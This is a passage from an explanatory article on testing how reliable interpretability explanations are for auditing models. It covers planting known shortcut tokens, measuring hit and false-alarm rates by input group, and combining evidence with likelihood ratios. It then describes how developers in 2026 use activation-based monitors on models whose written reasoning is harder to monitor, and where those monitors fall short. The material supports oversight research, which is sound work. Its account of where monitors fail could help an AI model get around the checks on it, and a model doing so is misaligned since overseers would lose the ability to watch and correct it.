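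A developer with one network could instead explain the same input at several checkpoints and correlate the results. This would take little compute, but it would probably overstate reliability. Late checkpoints from one run tend to be close to the same solution, whereas separate runs can reach different ones, as Rabanser illustrates by comparing checkpoints with independently trained networks. An explanation could therefore be similar across five late checkpoints but different after retraining.

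### How to measure the rates

To use weights, an overseer would first have to replace the invented rates with measured ones. The method below combines tests from earlier studies, and nobody appears to have carried it out in full.

The overseer first chooses the score that will sort the inputs and sets the cutoffs between groups, before looking at any explanations. If the weights are for new inputs, the score has to work without a training record, and the test inputs have to come from outside the training data. Measuring the rates on training examples and applying them to new inputs would assume that this score sorts inputs the same way the training record does.

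Next, the overseer plants a known cause by training two copies of the network on reviews that contain a made-up token. In one copy's training data, the token usually matches the label, so it helps the network predict the label. In the other copy's data, the token is equally common but appears at random. An explanation that highlights the token counts as a hit for the first copy and a false alarm for the second, because the token didn't help the second copy predict labels in training.

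Even the first network may not use the token in every review, so the overseer has to check each one. The overseer can replace the token with one that signals the opposite label and see whether the probability falls sharply. This is a better check than deleting the token, because the praise in an easy review may be enough for the prediction without it. The replacement test also doesn't rely on the explanation method.

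Planting a token can also move examples between groups. A token that nearly always matches the label would make most reviews easy and leave few ambiguous ones to test. The overseer can make the token less reliable until every group is large enough, but has to sort the inputs again after each change. To create a memorized group, the overseer can mislabel a few training reviews, add a unique word to each, and retrain without them to confirm that the network had memorized them. This group can only inform the weights for training examples.

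The overseer then matches the groups on the finished network's confidence and counts the hits and false alarms in each. Small samples give very uncertain weights, as the next table shows for the rates used earlier. Each range is an approximate 95% interval for the probability after a flag, assuming the starting estimate of 20% is exact.

| Group | 40 inputs that used the token, 40 that did not | 100 inputs that used the token, 100 that did not |
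|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 44% to 84% | 52% to 78% |
| Easy | 21% to 48% | 25% to 43% |
| Memorized | 11% to 33% | 14% to 28% |

The invented rates for ambiguous and easy inputs are far apart, yet their ranges overlap with 40 inputs of each kind and only separate with 100. Real differences may be smaller and would require larger samples, especially because matching on confidence removes many inputs.

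Before using the weights, the overseer should test them on new inputs with a different planted cause and compare them with a single weight for all inputs. One measure is the average squared difference between the estimated probability that the network used the shortcut and the truth (1 if it did, 0 if it did not). For the 1,000 reviews above, this error would be .160 if the auditor ignored the explanations, .148 with one weight for all of them and .141 with separate weights. Separate weights account for less than half of the total improvement because most of the reviews are easy, but they could still matter to an auditor who can examine only a few flags.

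The overseer should also calculate the rates separately for each demographic group, since a method can have a good average rate and still work badly for one group. Planted tokens are simpler than most natural shortcuts, so the measured hit rates are likely higher than they would be in real use.

### What developers rely on in 2026

Developers of large language models are well placed to run such tests because they have the training data and checkpoints. They also have more reason to rely on interpretability than they did a few years ago. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to research that could help safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier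 Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read a model's internal activations, and it already runs some in production. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can judge by practical results.

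These statements concern whole tools, and an overseer could follow them without sorting inputs by training history. For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation-to-text tool in audits, they checked its findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt or using a different interpretability method.

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to only 33%. If a second test with a ratio of 8 also indicates a shortcut, and its errors are independent of the flag's, the probability rises to 80%. For a language model that saw most of its training text only once, a second test is also easier to obtain than a training record for each input.
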